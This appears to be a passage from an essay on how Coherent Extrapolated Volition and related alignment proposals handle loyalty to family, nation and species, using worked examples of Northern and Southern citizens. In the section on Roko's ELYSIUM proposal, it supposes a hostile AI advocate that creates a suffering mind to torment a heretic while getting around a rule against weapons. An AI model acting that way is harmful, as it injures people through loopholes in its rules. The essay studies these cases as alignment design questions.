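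Yudkowsky's later acceptance of a fallback is closer to his 2004 position than it appears. In 2004 he already allowed programmers to stop the process, though not to direct its outcome, and he equated their three tries at a starting procedure to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. The later check also has three possible outcomes, so the contributors' votes give them the same amount of influence. But that figure covers only the choice among outcomes. The designers also chose the test for the fallback, and its requirement to care about other people's welfare is a moral standard, just as a right would be.

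The appeal to poetic justice works against someone who believes that the powerful may do as they like, but it doesn't work against Tomas. He believes that the faithful may punish heretics but not the reverse, so he can object to his own exclusion without contradicting himself. The builders would have to say that he is wrong about heretics.

Including every preference is also a moral choice. Yudkowsky concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and an AI that weighs Tomas's wish against a heretic's fear has already judged that wish worth considering. The objection therefore doesn't show that an unfiltered CEV is neutral, but it is a reason to prefer filters that rely as little as possible on the designers' own morality. Ignoring preferences that people would disown relies on it least, and Yudkowsky's fallback at least waits until the unfiltered result has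 proved intolerable.

Cederborg's rule requires more assumptions, but it gives everyone the same protection, and people who disagree about almost everything else could want it for themselves. Even Tomas could want it, because somebody considers him a heretic. He might still refuse it if he cares more about punishing others than about his own safety.

A similar justification for ignoring Maria's love is much harder to find. She doesn't disown it, her son welcomes it, and she wishes no other child harm. Designers who filtered it out would have to assume that impartiality is correct, which most of the people whose volition they were extrapolating would deny.

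## Who is counted, and why loyal people might accept equal weight

Loyalty can also affect the result before extrapolation begins, when someone chooses the extrapolation base, the set of individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates and counts. A programmer who wanted to favour the North could leave Southerners out of the base instead of filtering their wishes or giving them less weight.

Suppose the ten people count a foreigner 0.6 times as much as a compatriot, wellbeing is logarithmic, and the AI adds up utilities. If all ten are in the base, each Northerner gets about 10.4 of the 100 units and each Southerner about 9.4. If only the six Northerners are in the base, the figures are 11.9 and 7.1, which is exactly the split the Northerners want. But if all ten had become impartial during extrapolation, everyone would get 10 units whichever of them the AI consulted.

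Who is in the base therefore matters only as far as loyalty survives extrapolation. Some people expect little of it to survive. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes researchers who take non-nationalism for granted. They often say that it shouldn't matter who does the job if it is done correctly, because the right method won't end with one country's flag tiled across the universe. Someone who believed this about CEV would expect to lose nothing by including the Southerners. A Northerner who insists on a Northern base presumably expects Northerners to stay partial to the North.

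### Why count everyone equally

Yudkowsky would count every living human and give each the same weight. He calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" with no prior claim to a larger vote than anyone else. On Arbital, the standard for the programmers is to do whatever would be least like being a jerk, and being unselfish isn't enough to meet it. A programmer who has the AI give everyone a volcano lair because he thinks volcano lairs are neat is still being a jerk to people who don't want one. The same is true of a well-meaning Northerner who arranges a Northern education for the whole world.

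Yudkowsky also wants to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. If it will serve whoever builds it, every nation has a reason to build it first or to sabotage the others. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that game theory gives you grounds to design an AI with other people in mind, even before you account for anyone's preference for an equal future. A loyal person could accept equal weight on these grounds without caring about foreigners.

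Equal weight for the living is also supposed to be a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. Arbital illustrates how this might work with Alice and Bob, who expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. Alice wants the AI to follow hers, but to win over Carol and two others, she has to convince them that her volition is more likely than Bob's to agree with theirs. If she succeeded, they would all be judging volitions by how well each matched their own, so they might as well agree to extrapolate everyone's. Agreeing to this is easiest before the AI has produced an answer.

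Loyal people often know enough to make a narrower deal. If Alice, Carol and one of the others are Northerners, Alice can tell her two compatriots that Northern volitions will favour the North, and she would probably be right. The three of them would have a majority and little reason to include Bob. Arbital's argument works best when people can't predict who will be on their side, and nationality makes that fairly easy to predict.

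### Dennis, who wants to own the world

Dennis objects that CEV is unfair because it won't give him the world. Yudkowsky directs his reply to whoever raised the objection, rather than to Dennis, and asks whether they, as a third party, want the programmers to listen to Dennis. Even an utterly selfish adviser does best to recommend ignoring such claims, because advisers can't replace Dennis's name with their own. Yudkowsky adds that he has only heard people protest on Dennis's behalf, never for themselves. If they proposed an alternative, they would have to defend it too.

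Loyalty makes third parties less neutral than this assumes. Dennis's mother, for example, might live very well in a world that Dennis owned. But if the names were deleted, she could only recommend giving the world to whoever claimed it, and that person is much more likely to be a stranger than her son.

A nation is harder to disguise. A Northerner could replace "the North" with "the nation that built the AI", and his advice would still refer to the North. To prevent this, the programmers would have to delete revealing descriptions as well as names, or ask people who didn't know which nation had built the AI.

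The argument also assumes that the programmers want advice. If Dennis writes the AI himself, nobody deletes his name. A nation that is sure of building the AI first is in the same position, because its leaders don't need a principle that outsiders would accept.

### Advice for an enemy

Yudkowsky addresses another argument to the people who write the AI. People sometimes asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built one, and he answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He also imagines more cautious al-Qaeda programmers, who have the same morals but fear ruining the future of Islam by mistake.

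One of them proposes a thought experiment in which an atheistic American Jew is writing a superintelligence, and asks what they could tell him that would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to study the Qur'an and carry it out would be useless, because he would ignore them. They need advice general enough to save people from mistakes those people don't know they are making. To persuade him to take it, they would point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

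So they follow it themselves. They would tell him to extrapolate a wiser self rather than trust his present one. In case his mistakes survived that, they would tell him to include the whole world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. Yudkowsky says he arrived at his own plan the same way, by asking what he would advise terrorists to do.

The programmers still worry that only a quarter of the world is Muslim, so they want the AI to extrapolate people far enough for the rest to convert. If most people already held a creed, its followers might prefer the AI to extrapolate people as little as possible.

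Yudkowsky assumes that these programmers are cautious. A group certain of its own truth would turn directly to its scripture rather than look for advice that could correct its errors.

Even a patriot who admits he could be wrong may be hard to persuade. The al-Qaeda programmers hold beliefs that could be false and that they expect other people to come to share. A Northern programmer who simply wants the North to prosper may not believe anything that a Southerner would deny. He could be wrong about what would help the North, but extrapolating only Northerners might correct that. His fear of being wrong is therefore a reason to extrapolate people, but not to include Southerners. If he also believes that Northerners morally deserve more, he could be wrong about that, and Yudkowsky's argument applies again.

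A better reason for the patriot to accept equal weight is that a Southern programmer might finish first. He would want that programmer to include everyone, and he could offer to do the same. Yudkowsky says that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but these two are patriots, and they may be working in secret. A small secret project has no need to compromise with its rivals, who may be reasoning the same way. The two programmers would need an agreement that each side could check, which is harder to arrange for a few people in a room than for nuclear weapons.

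Yudkowsky didn't know whether cautious projects with different loyalties would have anything to fight over. He thought they would probably admit that they didn't know either, and could agree not to care in the meantime. Agreeing would become harder if one nation learned to forecast its people's volitions and found that they would still put their nation first.

### Other ways to share out influence

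A commenter under the Arbital entry doubts that giving everyone alive equal weight is the obvious choice. A rich woman might want people weighted by their current influence. An old-fashioned man might want to count everyone who has ever lived, and a woman with many children might want to count future generations.

In the example, suppose the North has nine tenths of all wealth and power. It has 14 dead citizens and expects 4 births, while the South has 26 dead citizens and expects 26 births.

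| Who has weight | North's share of influence | South's share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Every living person, equally | 60% | 40% |
| Every living person, by current influence | 90% | 10% |
| Everyone living or dead, equally | 40% | 60% |
| Everyone living or yet to be born, equally | 25% | 75% |

Each nation can find a rule that suits it and a principle to support the rule. The rich might say that they earned their influence by saving while others used their capital. That is reasonable for some fortunes, but not for those that came from conquest. The Southerners could say that most of the people the AI will affect haven't been born. Yudkowsky cares about those people too, and expects there may be trillions of them, but he thinks the living "carry the seed complexity" from which future people's values will grow. Counting the unborn would also be difficult in practice, because who is born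 will depend partly on what the AI does.

Wisdom is another possible basis for weighting. When a questioner suggested that some rare individual might have a better goal than everybody else, Yudkowsky asked how the AI would recognise that person. If it trusted whoever considered themselves wise, it would reward conceit. If the programmers defined wisdom, they would be taking over the world by proxy, as al-Qaeda programmers would by telling the AI to extrapolate wise men of their choosing. He would leave the definition to a majority of extrapolated people, but even then he dislikes weighting by wisdom because it would disenfranchise the rest. And if even our best people aren't good enough without extrapolation, he asks why the AI shouldn't extrapolate everyone.

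*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* accepts that all of humanity is the obvious group but prefers to start with a selected part of it. The post warns against relying on one person, who might be a psychopath whose kinder values wouldn't win out even if he knew more. A larger group reduces that risk, but it won't average out a loyalty that all its members share. A thousand carefully chosen Northerners would include few psychopaths, but the whole group might still put the North first.

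### Whether powerful people would agree

The same commenter under the Arbital entry points out that equal weight may be a bad way to prevent conflict. The natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Counting everyone equally would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

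This problem came up again in a 2025 online debate about CEV, where a sceptic expected any real bargain to over-represent heads of state and the staff of AI companies. In the sceptic's view, a few powerful people, some speaking for nations, would probably negotiate an improvised division. The sceptic knew of no bargain that had ever weighted everyone in the world equally, and added that even most democracies don't work that way internally.

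A defender of equal weight agreed that the bargaining problem was hard, but argued that any reasonable division would be so much better than a fight over the AI that the details were not worth quarrelling about. The more complicated a proposal became, the more likely people were to race for control instead. A simple principle would also be easier to check for in an AI's instructions. The defender added that many countries already come surprisingly close to one person, one vote. Someone else replied that governments had given their people a voice partly because they needed their labour and ideas, and that this might not last.

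This disagreement depends largely on how much a fight would destroy. Suppose the North would win a fight over the 100 units nine times out of ten, and each nation values every unit equally.

| Units the fight destroys | Average value of fighting for the North | Average value of fighting for the South | Units for the North that both would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81 | 9 | 81 to 91 |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 45 to 95 |
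| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 100 |

Equal shares per person would give the North 60 units. The North would accept them if a fight destroyed half the stock, but not if it destroyed only a tenth. The defender's position therefore depends on a fight being very destructive, which is plausible if racing nations would lose control of the AI. Even then, the North could hold out for 80 units. An obvious rule gives both sides a point at which to stop bargaining, but powerful people may find it just as obvious that shares should follow power.

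Another participant thought ordinary people could demand equal weight together because the powerful would try to skew the result. The powerful wouldn't have to volunteer to give up influence, but people with different loyalties, including some who would do better under another rule, would have to unite behind this one.

### How counting heads helps large groups

Giving each person equal weight gives a larger nation more total weight than a smaller one. Some of that advantage is reasonable, because six people need more food than four. But when the AI adds up loyal people's utilities, each member of the larger nation also gets more, as the Northerners did when everyone had a care weight of 1 for compatriots and 0.25 for foreigners.

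Births can reverse this. Suppose a Southern couple has four children who grow up with the same loyalties as everyone else, so that there are now eight Southerners and six Northerners. Each Southerner's wellbeing then has a total weight of 9.5 in the sum, and each Northerner's has 8. With logarithmic wellbeing, each Southerner gets about 7.7 units and each Northerner about 6.5. One large family has moved the advantage to the South and also gained influence within it, since six people now speak for the family's interests, compared with two for a childless couple.

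If nations knew the date of the count in advance, they would have a reason to raise their birth rates before it. The programmers could count only people alive on some earlier date, but that would leave out babies born since.

If each nation had equal weight, nations couldn't gain influence by adding people, but they could gain it by splitting up. If the South divided itself into two countries of two people, each of the three countries could claim a third of the units. Every Southerner would get about 16.7 units and every Northerner about 5.6. The programmers would also have to decide whether Clara, who has a Southern father, counted as a Northerner, and what to do about people with no nation, questions they could avoid by giving each person equal weight instead.

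### Humanity as a favoured group

A rule that counts every living human equally still favours humans over other animals, and the living over the dead. Arbital gives several reasons for leaving animals out of the base:

- It might be a mistake to give them a say. If people would decide on reflection that animals should have one, their extrapolated volitions can arrange it.
- Extrapolated animals might want something terrible. They could outvote humans and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals.
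- Animals don't fund the project, allow it to go ahead or get angry at being left out. People who care about them can use some of their own influence on their behalf.

In 2004, Yudkowsky also left it to a later majority to decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens. He listed keeping them in cages among the practices that might one day horrify us.

Arbital concedes that two arguments for excluding animals would equally support extrapolating only the project's contributors. Including other people could also be a mistake, and their volitions might also contain some horror. Arbital therefore justifies counting all humans and no animals on the grounds that animals can't help, obstruct or rebuke the project.

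But young children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't do these things either, and Arbital includes them. Ignoring powerless living people seems more like being a jerk than ignoring the dead does. Living people will also be present in the future, and their relatives might take offence if they were ignored. A dog may also live to see that future, and its owner may take offence too. One real difference is that a baby will normally grow up to have views about the world. Without some such difference, preferring the baby to the dog looks like loyalty to one's own species.

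Arbital treats the dead as a harder case than animals, because their volitions would be less alien and some of them contributed to the project's ideas. The entry still starts with the living, who are a simple group to identify, and a large majority of them could vote to include someone like the physicist Leo Szilard. If nobody does, Arbital observes, he "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". A Southerner devoted to her ancestors would have to use her own influence to advance their wishes. The entry leaves intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe to the same later decision, partly because many of them might want things as alien to us as a parasitic wasp's wishes.

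Some people would rather include all sentient beings from the start. The AI could partly do this by giving weight directly to animals' wellbeing, without obeying their extrapolated wishes. Suppose each of the ten people has a care weight of 0.05 for a horse. If the horse counts only because these people care about it, its wellbeing has a total weight of 0.5. Adding the horse's own wellbeing with a weight of 1 would raise the total to 1.5, and would protect a horse that nobody cared about. But somebody would have to choose that weight, and people who disagreed with it might refuse to support the project.

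One participant in the 2025 debate feared that such demands would multiply. If vegans insisted on counting animals, environmentalists insisted on trees and ancestor worshippers insisted on their dead, and each group refused to join until it got its way, there would be no agreement and the strong would do as they liked. This is a practical reason to count only living humans, and someone who thinks animals deserve a say could accept that limit as a compromise.

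The promise that humans can admit animals later is less reassuring. Suppose the six Northerners left the Southerners out of the base but promised to admit them if the Northerners' own extrapolated volitions favoured it. The Southerners would probably refuse to cooperate, because they would be relying on people who might still put the North first. Chimpanzees would be relying on humans in the same way, but they could not respond by withholding cooperation.

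## Giving loyalties separate domains or shared rules instead of one combined goal

Who is in the extrapolation base matters because CEV combines their wishes into one goal. An AI could avoid this by giving each person or group a separate domain where nobody else's wishes count. Alternatively, people could use many AI systems, each following rules that people with different loyalties can accept. Either way, people could keep their loyalties as they are. But those loyalties could still conflict where domains or groups meet, and somebody would have to decide how to settle the conflicts.

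### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) divides aligning an AI with humanity into three parts: learning what each person values, combining those values, and building a system that acts on the result. He thinks the second part may be impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes skipping it. Each person would live in a simulated universe that an AI continually adjusts to fit that person's extrapolated volition. People could enter as software copies of their minds, or keep their bodies while robots looked after them. Someone could choose to be a king, a slave or a selfish man among altruists.

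Nothing inside such a universe has to be fair, so Maria could put her son first in everything. But her son would have his own universe, and Yampolskiy allows the other inhabitants of hers to be philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. Maria wants her son to be happy, and a zombie son could smile at her but couldn't be happy or unhappy.

To live with her real son, Maria would have to share a universe with him. Yampolskiy permits this if both accept a common set of values, and he would give each a "divorce" option. The shared universe would suit each of them less well than a separate one would. So Maria and her son would still have to combine their values, but only with each other's.

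Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is strictly better for every possible agent except those who want other agents' values served less well. That exception covers Tomas, who wants heretics punished, but not a grandmother who wishes her grandchildren well and wants them to keep coming to Sunday dinner. If they all prefer universes of their own, she gets less of what she wants than she does now.

A superintelligence outside the simulations would divide resources among them. Yampolskiy lists this as a concern but gives no rule for the division. Suppose the ten people's 100 units are computing power and each person gets 10. An impartial person would choose this division, and a loyal Northerner can decide only what to do with her own 10. Impartiality therefore still applies to the size of each share, though it would not if the superintelligence gave larger universes to people who were already rich.

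### Utopias with rules between them

In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests something similar but pays more attention to the borders between domains. Each person would have an AI advocate to represent them and build them a personal utopia, and people could pool their resources to share one. Baseline rules would forbid unwanted torture and the use of a utopia as a weapon. Roko thinks people might negotiate these rules with AI help when they set up the system.

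The case for separation is that most human conflicts come from living close together. Roko notes that very isolated people need little policing, and expects most disputes to become easier negotiations over each person's share of general-purpose resources. But he admits that the remaining disputes "could get messy", because people will bargain over rights in one another's utopias.

One of his suggestions is a simulated war. If someone spends resources on a computation you object to, you can stop it by giving up an equal amount, without having to attack the whole system. Both amounts are destroyed, so both sides have a strong reason to negotiate.

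This works badly when people need few resources and have strong hatreds. Suppose each of the ten people has 10 units of computing power and needs 3 to stay alive. The six Northerners could give up 40 of their 60 units to destroy everything the Southerners have, and the remaining 20 would keep all six alive. Striking first wouldn't save the Southerners. If they gave up 28 units, the most they could give up and still survive, the North would have 32 left and the South 12. The North could then give up 12 more to destroy the South's 12, and would again have 20.

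In the discussion under Roko's post, Cederborg makes the same objection about ten people who want little for themselves and use the mechanism to kill nine others. They could also threaten people one after another, demanding that each change how they live. Roko would ban threats. Cederborg replies that these people aren't bluffing, so if they couldn't make threats, they would do what they would otherwise have threatened.

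A hostile advocate could also get around the rule against weapons. In Cederborg's new example, Bob wishes nobody harm, but he wants his utopia to have been built by an ethical AI, and he believes an AI is wicked if it leaves heretics unpunished. Steve is a heretic. Bob's advocate might create a mind that resembles what Steve could have become. This mind would agree to exist and would then suffer because of how it was made, although nobody tortured it. Steve would regard it as a version of himself and be horrified. Roko could forbid this trick, but Cederborg argues that a clever AI trying to hurt Steve will find another.

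Roko would rather hide people from one another, so that Bob's advocate never learned that Steve existed. Cederborg objects that this would mean deleting everyone's memories of Steve, including those of conversations about him. It would also make people harder to extrapolate, because a man who forgot his worst enemy might no longer understand why he and his brother became so close.

### What more resources can settle

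Separate domains work best when resources are plentiful. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argues that AIs with enough resources can satisfy people who still disagree. If two people each want at least one apple, two apples will satisfy them both. If there is only one apple, conflict may be inevitable unless something else decides who gets it. He concludes that properly analysing whether an AI's goals are compatible with human values requires knowing what resources the AI will have.

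The words "at least one" matter because some large amount might satisfy Henrik, but no amount would satisfy Oskar if his country's rival had just as much.

A homeland is harder to multiply than apples. Suppose the North and the South both want the same shrine. Each could have a perfect copy in its own simulated universe, and Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best for people to forget that they aren't in the original world. A Southerner who forgot would be content, but she would be like Fred happily taking home box A and never learning that the diamond was in box B. She wants the shrine her ancestors built, and if she knew more, she would know that she didn't have it. A universe meant to fit her extrapolated volition can't rely on a deception that her extrapolated volition would reject.

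Some people may care only about what the place is like to live in, and a copy would satisfy them. Others might accept a copy if the rival nation also had to accept one and nobody owned the original. That would be a settlement between the two nations, and the AI couldn't reach it by fitting each universe to its owner separately.

A shared child is harder still. Suppose Clara's Northerner mother and Southerner father separate while she is small, and each wants to raise her in their own nation's domain. Yampolskiy mentions that software copies of a person from different points in life could live in separate simulations, so each parent could raise a version of Clara. But both parents might love both versions and miss the one who was away. Copying Clara also wouldn't settle what either version should learn about the other parent's nation.

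Roko quotes a rule for children from Scott Alexander's essay on Archipelago, an imagined world of self-governing communities. A central government requires every child to take a class about the other communities and tells each child how to ask to leave their own. This limits how much devoted parents can shape their children. The teacher must be impartial between communities, or the class becomes recruitment for one of them.

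People also care about what happens in domains they will never enter. Roko expects most people to want a utopia full of other people with themselves at the top. A Northerner might fill his domain with simulated Southerners who are happy to serve him. Real Southerners could find this intolerable even though they had lost nothing, and the servants might not want anyone to interfere. Roko sees no neat boundary between harm and consent in such cases. An authority that inspects every domain for miserable inhabitants would have to decide what counts as misery, even among people who say they are content.

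### Why Yudkowsky would not begin with separate domains

Yudkowsky accepts that giving each person their own wish might be a good final arrangement. He opposes starting with it because, like built-in rights, it might be impossible to undo. People who each controlled only their own domain could not rewrite the rules for where those domains ended and how they affected one another, so the programmers would have to get these rules right on the first attempt. He says he would start with an individual procedure if it could become collective and a collective one couldn't become individual.

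His argument gives someone unsure about the borders a reason not to fix them in advance, but it doesn't show that a collective procedure would draw fair ones. If the six Northerners still put the North first, they might assign the port to a Northern domain before agreeing to leave everyone alone. They might also permit too much inside the domains. Yudkowsky worries that if most people turned out selfish, they might let anyone with computing power use it however they liked, even to create and torture innocent beings.

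He also thinks a world of sealed domains would lose something. He used to want a rule against affecting another person even slightly without their consent, but changed his mind because "a hell of a lot of human nature goes kerplooey" without such effects. Family life is full of them, as when a man tells his sister, unasked, that her fiancé is a fraud.

Children are his main example. If infants became the super-infants he feared, someone checking the result would see "weeping and bereft parents". He suggests that humanity might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. Such a rule could protect parents' hopes without placing the child in their domain for life.

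### Different rules for different roles

People who still share one world need rules for living together. Tan and colleagues doubt that an AI should aim at aggregate preferences. They propose many AI systems instead of a single powerful one that serves all of humanity's preferences. Each system would follow norms suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate those norms.

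One of their objections to adding up preferences is that it confuses what people want with how they think an AI should act. Suppose Maria wants her son to get the last place on a hospital trial. If you ask her how the hospital's AI should allocate places, she may say that it should ignore who a child's mother is. An AI that maximised everyone's preferences would give weight to her wish for her son, while a hospital AI that followed a norm for its role would use her judgement about how hospitals should allocate places.

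Norms for four roles might look like this:

| The AI's role | It may favour | It may not |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's assistant | Her son | Forge his medical records |
| The hospital's allocation system | The sickest child | Favour a child because of who the parents are |
| Trade negotiator for Henrik's country | Its own country | Break a treaty the country has signed |
| Arbitrator between two countries | Neither country | Take orders from either |

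Other parents can accept the first row because their own assistants may do the same for their children. This is like the agreement that everyone may favour their own, but it also specifies where the favouring has to stop. Maria and her assistant don't have to care equally about every child, but the hospital's system has to treat the children equally, even if everyone who works there is as partial as she is.

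Roles can conflict too. If Maria works at the hospital and asks her assistant to move her son up the waiting list, the assistant needs to know whether it is serving her as a mother or as an employee. Most people would say the hospital's norms apply once she uses the hospital's powers. Impartiality therefore applies again in public roles, but perhaps only toward the people the role serves. A health service could treat all citizens equally and turn foreigners away.

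The norm may depend on who negotiates it. Tan and colleagues would include all relevant stakeholders, but people disagree about who is relevant. A Northern hospital might consult only Northerners, while a Southerner living just across the border thinks her child has a stake in its waiting list. Leaving her out of the negotiation has the same effect as leaving Southerners out of the extrapolation base.

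A collection of role norms doesn't need a single ranking of all possible outcomes for everyone, so Harsanyi's theorem about such rankings doesn't directly apply to it. But two assistants that follow their roles perfectly can still produce a bad result. Nora's and Samir's assistants would each help their own family's child and together leave both children worse off, unless their norms let them make binding exchanges.

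### Living together without agreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, also start from the question of how people with different aims can live together. In their view, societies contain disagreements that no argument will remove, and stay together because they have ways of settling conflicts. They reject the idea that a society has a deep, perhaps hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, so that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. They cite Yudkowsky's 2004 essay as a source of that idea.

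This is slightly unfair to CEV, which allows for lasting disagreement. But CEV does concern what people would want in common after reflection, whereas Leibo and colleagues ask what lets a village function now, while two families still want the same field.

Part of their answer is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which depends on the situation and is often arbitrary. People approve or disapprove of one another's behaviour, and among strangers these reactions form general norms. Some norms are written rules, such as laws, and others are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to someone. Changing the norms among strangers takes people acting together.

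Leibo and colleagues treat family and friends as a separate case, because what is appropriate between them depends on their particular history. Two friends may take turns paying for dinner, so who should pay tonight depends on who paid last time. A daughter may owe her father a visit that she wouldn't owe another old man. An AI that applied the norms for strangers within a family would misunderstand most of what its members do for one another.

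Their theory therefore leaves room for partial loyalty without justifying it from an impartial standpoint. When two families are in dispute, the village's customs or courts settle the matter. The settlement has to keep the community together, but it doesn't have to give everyone equal weight. An elder who always favours the older family might keep the community together for generations. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that shared standards can also keep bad behaviour in place.

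This approach is harder to apply to nations, since two nations may have no court that both accept. One assistant could behave appropriately in the North and another in the South, while each helped its government claim the port. The theory explains why the two nations need a common way to settle the dispute, which they would have to create if none existed.

### A fixed floor under local loyalties

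Local standards can be bad. In some places people expect an official to find his nephew a job and think less of him if he doesn't. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, warn that an AI fitted to local preferences would be pressured to help with bribes and nepotistic hiring. They propose a floor that local values cannot override. The AI should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above that floor, communities could differ in their manners and in how they trade off legitimate values.

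This keeps CEV's distinction between what people ask for and what they would want on reflection. Kazeev and Phan observe that users say they value honesty but reward AI systems for agreeing with them. The floor is meant to serve the considered wish for an honest system. But Kazeev and Phan choose the four requirements themselves rather than asking an AI to extrapolate what people would want. They defend the requirements partly by the kind of society the requirements make possible.

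They also criticise the idea of negotiating norms, because people who hold bad values may agree on bad norms. Suppose the officials and most families in a town are happy for jobs to go to relatives. Even if the unemployed orphan counts as a stakeholder, the others can easily outvote her, so a fixed floor protects her better than a negotiation would.

The lawfulness requirement adds a limited kind of impartiality. Kazeev and Phan use "the rule of law" to mean rules that officials apply predictably and impersonally, without selective enforcement. An assistant could help a father teach his daughter to pass an exam without having to care equally about every candidate, but it could not help him bribe the examiner.

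But officials can impersonally apply a law that favors one group. A law that reserves the best jobs for Northerners is predictable if every employer obeys it, but enforcing it evenly does nothing for a Southerner. Kazeev and Phan say their argument doesn't assume that every statute is just, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. They also let an AI refuse a task when it can't meet all the requirements. Refusing would keep the AI from taking part in the discrimination, but it wouldn't open those jobs to Southerners.

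Two nations in a border dispute may disagree about the law itself. If a port is Northern under Northern law and Southern under Southern law, an instruction to be lawful doesn't tell an AI which claim to support. Requiring accuracy and honesty would at least prevent the AI from forging an old treaty, but the nations would still need a court or an agreement to settle the dispute.

Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that people who wanted to program "Four Great Moral Principles" into an AI never asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong four. This objection is weaker against Kazeev and Phan, who write about AI systems that developers can retrain and expect to enforce the requirements more strictly as institutions allow. It would be much stronger against a permanent floor in a superintelligence that nobody could correct.

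### Flourishing that people define for themselves

*Positive Alignment* gives users more control over what they should aspire to. It distinguishes "consented guidance", where a user authorises an AI to align their immediate actions with their higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else chooses those goals. A father who keeps working late could ask his assistant to remind him that he wants to see more of his children. Another could choose a system that simply follows his instructions.

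This resembles the clause in CEV about being more the people we wish we were, but the user has to ask for it. An AI following CEV could conclude that the patriot who backs the ruinous tariff would oppose it if he knew more, and act on that conclusion. Under consented guidance, his assistant might explain the damage, but he could still back the tariff. The proposal is therefore less likely than CEV to override someone's loyalty by mistake, but if he never asks for help, it is also less likely to correct a loyalty he would eventually regret.

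Loyalty is part of the good life that these systems would support. *Positive Alignment* includes close relationships in its account of human flourishing and cites research from several countries on the importance of social connection. An assistant could therefore help Maria be a devoted mother without first showing that her devotion is best for the world.

The proposal would let both individuals and communities decide what their AI systems pursue, and the two can disagree. Suppose a devout village chooses an assistant that encourages obedience to parents, and a daughter there wants help applying to a university abroad. To serve the village's idea of flourishing, the assistant would have to discourage her, even though her own idea of flourishing calls for helping her leave. The village can't settle this conflict impartially because it is one of the parties.

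*Positive Alignment* proposes many legitimate centres of oversight, with institutions that include audits and ways of resolving disputes. The daughter could appeal to someone outside the village. If that person had to treat her wishes as seriously as her parents', resolving disputes at this border would also depend on impartiality. But the village might accept only an overseer who shared its faith, and the university only one who didn't.
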